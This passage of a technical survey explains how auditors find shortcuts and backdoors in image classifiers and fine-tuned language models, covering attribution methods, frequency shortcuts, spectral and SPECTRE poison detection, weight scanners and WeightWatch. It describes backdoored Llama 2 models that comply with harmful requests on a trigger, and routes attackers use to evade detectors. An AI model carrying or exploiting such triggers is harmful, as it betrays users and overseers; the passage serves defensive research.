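Influence functions helped only if the test picture contained the cue, in which case the top-ranked training pictures tended to contain it too. Those training pictures also belonged to the correct class more often than with a network that had not learned the shortcut, so someone who had not noticed the cue might find them reassuring.

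### What people made of the explanations

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, then judged networks that classified dog breeds. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
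|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the faulty networks from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Participants shown influence functions also gave sound networks a 3, so this method seems to have made them doubtful in general. Participants rejected the faulty networks only when they had both the warning and TCAV and the cue was visible.

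### Why a blur leaves no spot

The conservation rule explains part of the problem. Suppose a network's output is 10 and all of it comes from the cue. The X-rays were 299 by 299 pixels, or 89,401 in total. If a tag covers 900 pixels, each receives about 0.011 of the relevance. If a blurred background covers 60,000, each receives about 0.00017, or 67 times less. Small random variations in the heatmap could easily hide values that low.

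Blur is also hard to show on a heatmap because it means that neighbouring pixels have similar values, and a heatmap scores each pixel separately. Even a perfect heatmap that highlighted the whole background would only suggest that the network was using the background. The viewer would still have to guess whether the network was responding to the blur, the colour or the objects there.

Automatic concept search has the same difficulty. Adebayo and colleagues examined ACE, a tool that cuts pictures into segments and groups similar ones into candidate concepts. The cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

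### Shortcuts made of frequencies

Some shortcuts are by definition spread across the whole picture. A picture can be described as a sum of waves, each with a frequency (u, v) that gives its number of cycles across and down. For example, a row of four pixels with brightness 5, 3, 5 and 3 is a constant 4 plus a rapid wave that alternately adds and subtracts 1. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Every wave extends over the whole picture, so a network can rely on a few frequencies without depending on any particular place.

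Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, began by measuring which frequencies distinguish each class in the data. Let E_c(u, v) be the average strength of the wave (u, v) in pictures of class c. Their measure compares this class with every other class d:

ADCS_c(u, v) = Σ_{d≠c} sign(E_c(u, v) − E_d(u, v)).

A class's score goes up by 1 for each other class with a weaker wave and down by 1 for each with a stronger wave. With ten classes, the score lies between −9 and 9. If the wave for zebras is stronger than those of seven other classes and weaker than those of two, zebras score 5.

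In ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, zebras had high scores at middle and high frequencies, as their stripes would suggest. Hummingbirds had low scores at almost all frequencies. The network learned to separate these two classes sooner than most of the others. On artificial images, it first learned the class with the most distinctive frequencies, whether these were low or high.

This measure describes the data, so the researchers needed another test to find out which frequencies a trained network uses. They removed one frequency at a time from the pictures of a class and recorded how much the network's error rose. They then ran the network on test pictures that kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal had raised the error most. If the network still recognised the class, those frequencies were enough to identify it. If it also assigned pictures of other things to that class,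 the frequencies were biasing its answers towards that class. The researchers counted a class as having a frequency shortcut when both results occurred at high rates.

In the table, the first figure is the percentage of pictures in the class that the network still recognised, and the second is the percentage of other pictures that it wrongly assigned to the class. ResNet18 is a smaller version of ResNet-50.

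| Network and training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 80 / 12 | 54 / 19 | 80 / 4 |
| ResNet18 with AutoAugment | 26 / 1 | 18 / 6 | 22 / 1 |
| ResNet18 with AugMix | 16 / 1 | 88 / 24 | 34 / 3 |
| ResNet18 with altered textures | 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 98 / 55 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 / 5 | 70 / 23 | 42 / 4 |
| VGG-16 | 6 / 5 | 70 / 42 | 66 / 4 |

A larger network did not solve the problem. ResNet-50 relied less on the zebra frequencies but more on those for container ships, and it gained a shortcut for airliners. Even a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, recognised 92% of container ships from frequencies selected using a ResNet18.

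Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures, had mixed effects. AutoAugment weakened ResNet18's shortcuts for both zebras and ships. AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the ship shortcut. Replacing the pictures' textures, which should encourage a network to use shape, removed both but created a strong shortcut for Siamese cats. An auditor therefore can't assume that a network has no shortcuts after a standard correction.

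These shortcuts can also distort tests on new kinds of pictures. The researchers collected paintings, sketches, toys and other depictions of related classes. ResNet18 had learned to recognise zebras largely by texture, and it recognised only 3% of the horses, compared with an average of 37% across the ten new classes. It recognised 43% of the fishing vessels, but their textures resemble those of container ships, so the higher score may only mean that the shortcut still worked.

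### Frequency shortcuts on the full ImageNet

Testing frequencies one at a time is slow and misses those that matter only in combination. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) tested groups instead. Their program divides the frequencies into large blocks, tries many random selections containing 60% of the blocks, and keeps the selections on which the network performs best. It then divides those into smaller blocks and repeats. Six rounds leave about 5% of the frequencies (0.6⁶). Searching all 1,000 ImageNet classes took 220 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for the 2023 method.

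On ImageNet-10, the new search found strong shortcuts for six classes, while the older method had found two. The network recognised 90% of oxen with the 5% of frequencies that the new search chose, compared with 2% using the older method's choice. The 2023 results therefore probably understate how common these shortcuts are.

On the full ImageNet, both conventional networks and transformers had frequency shortcuts. In one extreme case, ResNet18 recognised 66% of window screen pictures when they were complete, but 94% when they were reduced to the selected frequencies. Classes with shortcuts generally did better than other classes on noisy or blurred pictures, because much of the texture survived, but they did worse on cartoons, paintings and other renditions.

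A frequency shortcut is therefore not always a fault. The 2025 search identifies frequencies that are sufficient for recognition, but the network may use other information too. One transformer had the most frequency shortcuts of the networks tested, but it also used other information, and it performed better on corrupted pictures than ResNet-50, which was about equally accurate on ordinary ones. Nobody has to guess the cue in advance, as they would when searching for a tag, but somebody must still work out what a scattered set of frequencies represents and whether the network should be using it.

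### Constructing the trigger

Heatmaps have another limitation with backdoors, because an auditor may have no picture that contains the trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared heatmaps with feature synthesis, which constructs an image that pushes the network towards a chosen answer. They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

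- Four were patches. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog".
- Four were styles applied to the entire picture. The texture of elephant skin made it answer "ice cream".
- Four were ordinary objects. A fork in the picture made it answer "cicada".

The researchers poisoned one training picture in 3,000 for each patch or style. The patch and style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of validation pictures, while the object triggers worked on only 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

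The researchers gave 16 attribution methods, including LRP, an unrealistic advantage by running them on pictures that contained a trigger patch. They measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's position and used a simple edge detector, which uses no information from the network, as a baseline. Most methods struggled to beat it, and only occlusion did so consistently. Occlusion covers parts of the picture in turn and measures how the output changes, much like the tests that confirmed the photo credit.

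The nine synthesis tools received no pictures of the triggers. Several of the better ones adjust an image generator until it draws a patch that makes the network give the chosen answer. One of the two new tools, SNAFUE, then searches a large collection of natural images for those that produce similar activations.

To score the tools, the researchers asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers from the resulting images, with eight options per question, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time. They did slightly better when shown the output of all nine tools together, but the difference was not statistically significant. No tool succeeded with the style triggers, which are diffuse, like a blur.

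Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis achieves more with less information. Synthesis did need less access to the triggers, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable because they scored heatmaps by position and synthesis by people's answers. The synthesis tools were also given the wrong answer to aim for, whereas an auditor without a suspicion would have to try all 1,000 classes. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted triggers, which are usually tied very strongly to their answers.

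SNAFUE also found faults in a ResNet18 that nobody had planted. Pasting a cat onto a picture of an envelope could make the network label it "carton", and pasting a young child onto a picture of a tandem bicycle could make it answer "tricycle". The researchers attribute both errors to biases in the training data. These findings are better evidence of how SNAFUE would perform in a real audit than its results on planted triggers, but they are individual examples and give no estimate of how many faults it missed.

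*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a later contest that used the same benchmark. One entry beat the 49% record, but style triggers remained hard to identify. Two of the five entries identified all four secret object triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). One of these two, TextCAVs, compared the backdoored network with an ordinary ImageNet network and listed the concepts that only the backdoored one was sensitive to.

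### What grouping heatmaps can add

Defenders of heatmaps can reply that these tests mostly evaluate them one at a time. Clustering all the heatmaps, as SpRAy does, can reveal a cue that appears in only some of the images.

Delzer and Bender argue that grouping can also deal with some diffuse cues. A background texture and a colour tint cover the same pixels, so a heatmap of the picture cannot separate them. In a deeper layer, different units may respond to each cue. Attributions computed there can then form separate clusters, even though a person could not read them as pictures. This answers the objection about overlap only if the network separates the two cues and the auditor finds the right layer.

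A shortcut can appear in different places in different pictures, so averaging all the heatmaps hides it. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, address this with three networks: the one under audit, one trained to predict a suspected attribute such as sex, and a reference trained on balanced data. For each picture, they rank the regions of all three heatmaps by importance, subtract what the reference explains from the other two, and check whether the remainders agree. If the remainders agree, the audited network may be using regions that reveal the attribute.

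Grouping the resulting maps revealed several patterns within a single data set, with different error rates. This helps an auditor decide which pictures to inspect, but the method can only locate a shortcut that is already suspected, because someone must first name the attribute and supply labels for it.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a method that searches for sounds that recur in the explanations of many recordings. Researchers built data sets with five misleading sounds, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three. For the fourth, wind, it reported only "a continuous sound", so an auditor would know that something was wrong but not exactly what. It raised no false alarms on classifiers without shortcuts.

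Many tests of new methods still use cues that are easy to see. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tested shortcut detection with a coloured square in the lower right corner of pictures of dogs. Such cues matter in practice. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used attribution to show that PubMedCLIP, a medical image model, rated X-rays as similar because of annotations printed on them. But a method that detects a square or a printed label may still miss a blur or a set of frequencies, and grouping cannot help find a backdoor if none of the pictures contains the trigger.

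## Finding poisoned training images with singular vectors

An attacker who plants a backdoor by data poisoning, or tampering with the training data, leaves the trigger in the training set. An auditor who has that set can search it for the trigger, but may have to find a few hundred poisoned images among tens of thousands.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used singular vectors to find poisoned training images. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. In their attacks, the attacker takes pictures of one class, such as aeroplanes, and changes one pixel or draws a small X or L on each. The attacker then labels them as another class, such as "bird", and adds them to the training set. When the developer unknowingly trains a network on these pictures, it learns that the mark means "bird"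 but still recognises ordinary aeroplanes. Its accuracy on normal test pictures stays at 92% to 93%, the same as without the attack.

### The algorithm

The auditor needs the training set, the network and a guess at m, the largest number of poisoned pictures that a class might contain.

1. Train the network on the whole training set, including any poisoned pictures.
2. Take all the training pictures with one label and record the activation aᵢ that each produces in a late layer.
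3. Calculate the average activation ā of the class and subtract it from each aᵢ.
4. Put the results in a table with one row per picture and find the top singular vector v, the direction in which the rows differ most.
5. Score each picture by its squared projection on that direction, sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā)·v)².
6. Remove the 1.5m pictures with the highest scores.
7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining pictures.

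The score measures how far a picture lies from the class average along v, and squaring makes both sides count equally.

The auditor does not know which class the attacker chose, so the algorithm removes pictures from all of them. If m is 500, it removes 750 from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. If the attacker targeted one class, at most 500 of the removed pictures are poisoned. The algorithm can clean a data set, but it cannot determine whether anyone has poisoned it.

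Tran and colleagues also tried the method directly on the pixels, but the signal was too weak. Photographs of birds differ in so many ways that one changed pixel hardly stands out. Training makes the later layers amplify whatever determines the label, which in the poisoned pictures is the trigger.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and a class contains 100 pictures, five of them poisoned. The activations of the 95 clean pictures have a mean of (0, 0) and a variance of 1 in every direction, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean along that direction. The five poisoned pictures all have the activation (10, 0).

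The poisoned points pull the mean of the class to (5 × 10/100, 0) = (0.5, 0). Along the horizontal axis, the average squared distance from this new mean is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 for the clean points and 9.5² = 90.25 for the poisoned ones. The horizontal variance of the whole class is therefore

(95 × 1.25 + 5 × 90.25) / 100 = 5.7.

The vertical variance is only 0.95, because the poisoned points add nothing to it. The main direction is horizontal, so v = (1, 0), which gives the following scores.

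| Point | After subtracting the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, (10, 0) | (9.5, 0) | 90.25 |
| Clean, (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.25 |
| Clean, (2, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 2.25 |
| Clean, (−2, 1) | (−2.5, 1) | 6.25 |

With m = 5, the algorithm removes seven points (7.5 rounded down), which are the five poisoned ones and two clean ones.

Suppose the clean pictures vary more in the vertical direction, with a variance of 9 instead of 1. The vertical variance of the whole class becomes 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, which is more than the horizontal variance of 5.7, so the main direction is now vertical. The poisoned points do not differ from the mean in that direction, so they all score 0, and the algorithm would remove seven clean points and keep all the poisoned ones.

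### When the method provably works

Let μ_C and μ_P be the average activations of the clean and poisoned pictures in a class, and let ε be the poisoned share, which must be below one half. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if

‖μ_C − μ_P‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

"Separates" means that, for some distance t from the overall mean along v, less than a fraction ε of the clean pictures lie farther away than t and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned pictures lie closer than t.

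This condition requires the gap between the two averages to be large compared with the spread inside each group, and rarer poison needs a larger gap. If σ² is 1, the gap must be about 7.7 units when 10% of the class is poisoned, 11 units at 5% and 24.5 units at 1%. In the first version of the example, 5% of the class was poisoned and the gap was 10, just short of the required 11. The method still worked, since meeting the condition guarantees success but isn't necessary for it. In the second version, σ² is 9 and the required gap rises to about 33.

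The proof splits the variance of the class along any direction u into three parts:

(1 − ε)·Var_C(u) + ε·Var_P(u) + ε(1 − ε)·(u·Δ)²,

where Δ is the difference between the two averages. The first two parts come from the spread inside each group and never add up to more than σ². The third is large only if u points roughly along Δ. When the gap is wide enough, the third part outweighs the others, so the direction of greatest variance must lie close to Δ. Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how many points can lie far from their mean, then shows that the groups hardly overlap along v.

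An auditor cannot check the condition in practice, since that would require knowing which pictures are poisoned.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. They measured attack success as the share of 1,000 test pictures with the trigger that the network gave the false label. The last column shows the same measure for a network trained on clean data, which also gives some of these pictures the false label.

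| Pictures and false label | Poisoned pictures | Success before | Poisoned pictures missed | Success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes as "bird" | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Aeroplanes as "bird" | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars as "cat" | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars as "cat" | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ships as "frog" | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
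| Ships as "frog" | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Cats as "horse" | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cats as "horse" | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The method missed the most poisoned images when the backdoor was weakest, but those were too few to restore it. Accuracy on normal images did not fall.

The singular values fit the theory. Adding the poisoned car images to the cat images created a new main direction, raising the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884 but the second only from 892 to 1,031. With the aeroplanes and birds, where the method missed more poisoned images, the largest value rose less, from 1,194 to 1,613.

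Several referees found the experiments too limited, according to the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper. They asked how well the method would work against an attacker who tried to evade it, or on a class such as "mammals" that contains very different animals. The paper includes a mild version of the second test, which merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets". The method found every poisoned picture labelled "pets" and missed at most six of those labelled "automobile". Cats and dogs look fairly similar, though, so this result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on more varied classes.

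The method uses only activations and labels, so it can be applied to data other than images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process computer code, where an attack succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

### Poison outside the main direction

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the problem in the second version of the worked example is common in real networks. The clean pictures often vary so much in another direction that the top singular vector does not pick out the poisoned ones.

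They tested the 2018 method on images of trucks labelled as deer. Some of their attacks made the poisoned images harder to find by dividing them into groups, each with a different pixel changed. At test time, the attacker changes all of these pixels at once. Other attacks added a faint wave pattern to the whole image. The table gives attack success after each defence.

| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | No defence | 2018 method | SPECTRE |
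|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |

With 125 poisoned pictures, the 2018 method made the backdoor stronger because it removed clean pictures of deer and left the poisoned pictures in. It also failed with 250 poisoned pictures and a single-pixel trigger, although Tran and colleagues had removed most of the poisoned pictures in similar attacks. Its success seems to depend on details of the trigger and the training.

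SPECTRE repairs the method by rescaling the activations before it looks for outliers. Each picture's activations had 4,096 numbers, too many to measure their spread reliably from about 5,000 pictures, so SPECTRE first keeps only the leading directions, usually fewer than 100. It then estimates the mean and spread of the clean pictures with a robust estimator, which a small share of bad points can hardly influence. Finally, it "whitens" the data, rescaling every direction so that the clean pictures have a variance of about 1 in each. In the second version of the example, this would divide the vertical coordinates by 3, and the poison would stand out again.

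SPECTRE also changes the score. After whitening, a direction with variance λ receives the weight

exp(α(λ − 1)/(λ_max − 1)),

where λ_max is the largest variance and α is 4. A picture's score is the weighted average of its squared projections on all the directions. The top direction has a weight of e⁴, or about 55, while a direction with the normal variance of 1 has a weight of 1. The score therefore concentrates on the most unusual directions without relying on a single one. In one test with 500 poisoned pictures, using only the top direction after whitening missed 118 of them, while the weighted score missed none.

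SPECTRE also worked on attacks without false labels. In these, the attacker takes real pictures of deer, distorts them slightly to make them harder to recognise, and adds small patches in the corners. A person checking the labels would see nothing wrong, but the network learns to rely on the patches. SPECTRE found all 125 poisoned pictures in one such attack, while the 2018 method found none.

SPECTRE can also identify the class the attacker chose, and it was right in every test in which the backdoor worked at least a third of the time. However, it picks the class with the most unusual scores, so it would pick one even in a clean data set. It still needs the training set and an estimate of how much of it is poisoned.

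### Too much poison

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, found a different weakness in the original method. Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set, using CIFAR-10 and a set of small chest X-ray images. All the poisoned images had the same false label, so they made up a much larger share of that class than of the whole set.

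Tamang ranked the images within each class and then pooled the classes, so the top images from clean classes rank alongside the poisoned ones. Even a perfect method would therefore have an AUROC below 1. The last column gives the highest possible AUROC, calculated from the class sizes.

| Data | Share of training set poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | AUROC | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
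| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The method separated poisoned X-rays from clean ones almost perfectly, so the falling AUROC for the X-rays comes from the pooling. On CIFAR-10, the method did well until half the class was poisoned. At that point it was hardly better than guessing, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

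Tamang does not explain this failure, but the worked example suggests a reason. If 50 points lie around 0 and 50 lie at 10, the mean is 5 and both groups have scores of about 25, so the scores do not separate them. The theorem excludes this case because it requires the poisoned share to be below one half. An attacker who can add thousands of pictures could therefore defeat the method by using more poison, though somebody might notice that a class has doubled in size.

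Tamang also tested activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one if it holds at most 35% of the class. The method found over 90% of the poisoned images in every case except the last, where it found none, probably because the two groups were about the same size. On clean CIFAR-10 data, it flagged about 3% of the images (roughly 1,500) in two of five runs, which an auditor could mistake for an attack.

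### Triggers that look like ordinary features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) question whether poison has to stand out. They pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained network then tended to classify other pictures containing hats as "cat". A similar effect can occur without any tampering with the training data, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball". They argue that a trigger is indistinguishable from any other feature without some assumption about the data or the attack. Spectral methods rely on poisoned and clean pictures having clearly different activations, and an attacker who knows this can design poison that lacks this difference.

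Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the network's average output for the given label on pictures with some feature, after training on exactly k other pictures that have it. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more example. A feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger. To illustrate the definition, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10, but their detector uses an approximation that needs less computation. The detector flags the pictures that contain the strongest feature, which could also be a shortcut that nobody planted.

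### Detectors that do not need the training data

Since auditors often cannot see the training data, several newer detectors look for traces of a backdoor in the weights instead.

In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examine only the last layer. This layer gives each class i a score of wᵢ·f + bᵢ, where f is the activation entering the layer, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the class's weights and bias. The trigger must make the target class win on almost any picture, and training often achieves this by making that class's weights or bias unusual. Their program, DFBScanner, computes up to 62 statistics for each class, such as the average weight, the bias and the similarity to other classes' weights. It combines them into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the average list for clean networks. If the two differ too much, it reports a backdoor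 and names the class with the highest score as the target.

DFBScanner detected 97.2% of 1,200 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 0.95% of 210 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per network. The most sensitive of seven older detectors found 88% of the backdoors but also flagged 59% of the clean networks. In another test of DFBScanner, on 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, it wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, about half of DFBScanner's alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 0.95%, but only about a fifth at 4.2%.

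DFBScanner needs no pictures, but Yu and colleagues set its thresholds using 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks with the same designs and training data as those they tested. An auditor with a single unusual network would not have such a collection. The scanner's results also come from networks that classify small images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year American intelligence research programme in which teams competed to detect backdoors. They found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models, when the teams had reference models for comparison, but was much less effective on large ones. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a large class of networks, whoever trains the network can plant backdoors that nobody can detect, even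 from all the weights.

Auditors can also search for an input that sets off the backdoor, as the feature synthesis tools did. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) does this using only the network's outputs and a few clean pictures. It adds a random trigger to the pictures and measures how consistently the network gives the wrong answer. It then repeatedly makes small changes to the trigger and keeps those that help. Early in the search, it also keeps some that don't, to make it less likely to get stuck. Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across the attacks they tried, but the auditor must first specify the general type of trigger, such as a patch, a colour filter or a warp.

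Searching for triggers takes far more computation than reading weights, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew. They also found that models often develop "natural" trojans, which nobody planted but which an attacker can exploit in the same way as planted ones, so a search that finds one has found a real fault. They consider the traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search.

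## Reading what fine-tuning changed in a language model

Companies and hobbyists release thousands of fine-tuned language models without their training data. By July 2025, anyone could download more than 3,000 versions of Llama 2 7B alone. An auditor who can't search the training data for poison can usually still get the base model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) introduce WeightWatch, a method that subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and looks for new behaviours in the difference.

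### From weights to directions

Most of a language model's weights are arranged in matrices. A matrix W turns an incoming activation a into the output Wa. If W_base and W_post are the same matrix before and after fine-tuning, their outputs for the same activation differ by

W_post a − W_base a = ΔW a, where ΔW = W_post − W_base.

In a model of this size, ΔW has millions of entries. Its singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple parts:

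ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the input, vᵢ, by adding one pattern, uᵢ, to the output with strength σᵢ. The strongest part comes first.

Suppose ΔW turns the input (0, 1) into (3, 0) and the input (1, 0) into (0, 0.1). The strongest part then has v₁ = (0, 1), u₁ = (1, 0) and σ₁ = 3, while the other part has a strength of 0.1. Fine-tuning has mainly changed the matrix's output for inputs along (0, 1), shifting it along (1, 0).

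Zhong and Raghunathan use a simple case to explain why the top directions should carry new behaviour. Imagine that fine-tuning repeats a single input v. At each step t, the program shifts the matrix by −η gₜvᵀ, where η is the step size and gₜ describes how the error depends on the matrix's output. After T steps, the total change is

ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ.

This matrix has only one nonzero singular value. Its input pattern points along v, and its output pattern is the change that training made in response. Real fine-tuning uses many different inputs, but a trigger phrase probably produces similar activations wherever it occurs. Its updates should therefore add up, while updates from varied text should partly cancel. A similar result is plausible in real fine-tuning, but only experiments can show whether it occurs.

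### Flagging unusual inputs

Language models usually have a design called a transformer, in which each layer contains two blocks that add their output to a running activation. WeightWatch decomposes the change in the last matrix of each block and keeps the top 20 output directions, or 40 per layer. As the fine-tuned model processes a text, the program compares the running activation a with each direction u by cosine similarity,

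cos(a, u) = (a·u) / (‖a‖‖u‖),

which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

The program first runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest similarity for every direction. If the range for one direction is −0.12 to 0.15 and a token in a new prompt has a similarity of 0.41, the program flags the prompt. It then widens the range to include 0.41, so the published hit rates apply to the first time a trigger appears.

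The expected number of false alarms follows from a short argument. Take n ordinary inputs from the same source, of which the first n − 1 have set the range. The last one falls outside it only if it has the lowest or the highest value of all n. Each input is equally likely to have the lowest value, so the chance of that is 1/n, and the same goes for the highest. One direction therefore raises a false alarm with probability 2/n, and t directions together do so with probability of at most

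2t/n.

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 40 = 1,280 directions. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor needs 2 × 1,280 / 0.01 = 256,000 inputs. In practice, the program skips the last three layers for numerical reasons, so there are 1,160 directions and the auditor needs 232,000 inputs.

The measured false alarm rates are much lower than this limit. In the backdoor experiments, which used about 45,000 conversations to set the ranges, the limit was about 5%, but the measured rate was between 0.2% and 0.7%. One likely reason is that the calculation adds up the false alarm rates for each direction as if no two alarms ever coincided, whereas a strange input probably sets off several at once. The limit is guaranteed only if new inputs resemble the old ones, although the false alarm rate was also under 0.4% on exam questions, which differ a good deal from chat.

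### Triggers and forgotten topics

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on versions of Llama 2 7B that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Some were fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, some were fully fine-tuned, and some were trained on human ratings that an attacker had poisoned.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged from prompt | Flagged by end of reply | False alarms |
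|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| Adapter | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| Adapter | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Adapter | A statement that the year is 2024 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| Adapter | OpenAI as the topic | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
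| Poisoned ratings | A fixed string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's summary gives a hit rate of 93% to 100% across the nine setups, but only eight fall in that range. The exception used "2024" and "OpenAI" as two of its trigger words, and the researchers attribute its low score to how common these words are in ordinary conversations. When they trained a similar model with three rare words, WeightWatch flagged 53% of prompts but still only 70% of completed replies, so common words explain only part of the failure.

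The results also depend on how the researchers made the backdoored models. Their first set of fully fine-tuned models often wrote incoherent text, and WeightWatch flagged as few as 56% of the triggered replies for one type of trigger. It did much better after they rebuilt the training data.

Even at these rates, most alarms in everyday use would be false, because so few prompts contain a trigger.

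WeightWatch clearly beat two alternatives on the five models trained on poisoned ratings. The first flags any prompt on which the two models' activations are unusually far apart. With 2% false alarms, it caught 97% of triggered prompts on one model but only 12% on another, because safety training had also moved the activations and the distance could not separate the two causes. The second, a black-box detector called BEAT, caught at most 32%. The researchers also looked for the main directions in the activations themselves, much as the spectral method for images does. This separated the triggered prompts when there were 313 of them, but not when there were ten.

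WeightWatch was then tested on models that developers had fine-tuned to "unlearn" a topic. It flagged 91% of exchanges about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of exchanges about harmful content in a model trained to block it. In a third model, which had unlearned hazardous biology and computer security, it flagged only 36%.

### Auditing three public models

These tests all measure monitoring, where the trigger eventually appears in someone's prompt. Before release, an auditor has no such prompt, and WeightWatch cannot reveal a backdoor unless the texts the auditor runs contain the trigger. WeightWatch can still show which ordinary texts come closest to the directions that fine-tuning added.

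Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three widely used open models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they took ten of the most extreme conversations at each end and had GPT-5.1 describe in at most ten words what each set had in common. They then counted keywords in the descriptions.

Emojis appeared in 26 descriptions for Qwen, two for Llama and one for OLMo. Llama had the most descriptions about mathematics. All three models had a few about prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, which surprised the researchers. Many other descriptions were too vague to be useful, and between 47% and 67% of them contained the word "multilingual".

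To check the emoji finding, the researchers gave the models 50 requests where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emojis in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The keyword count had correctly identified Qwen, but it did not show that OLMo used emojis about four times as often as Llama.

OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so the researchers could do a second check. They sampled 3,000 example answers and 3,000 preference examples (pairs of answers with the better one marked) and had a language model sort them by topic.

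| Topic | Share of example answers | Share of preference examples | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
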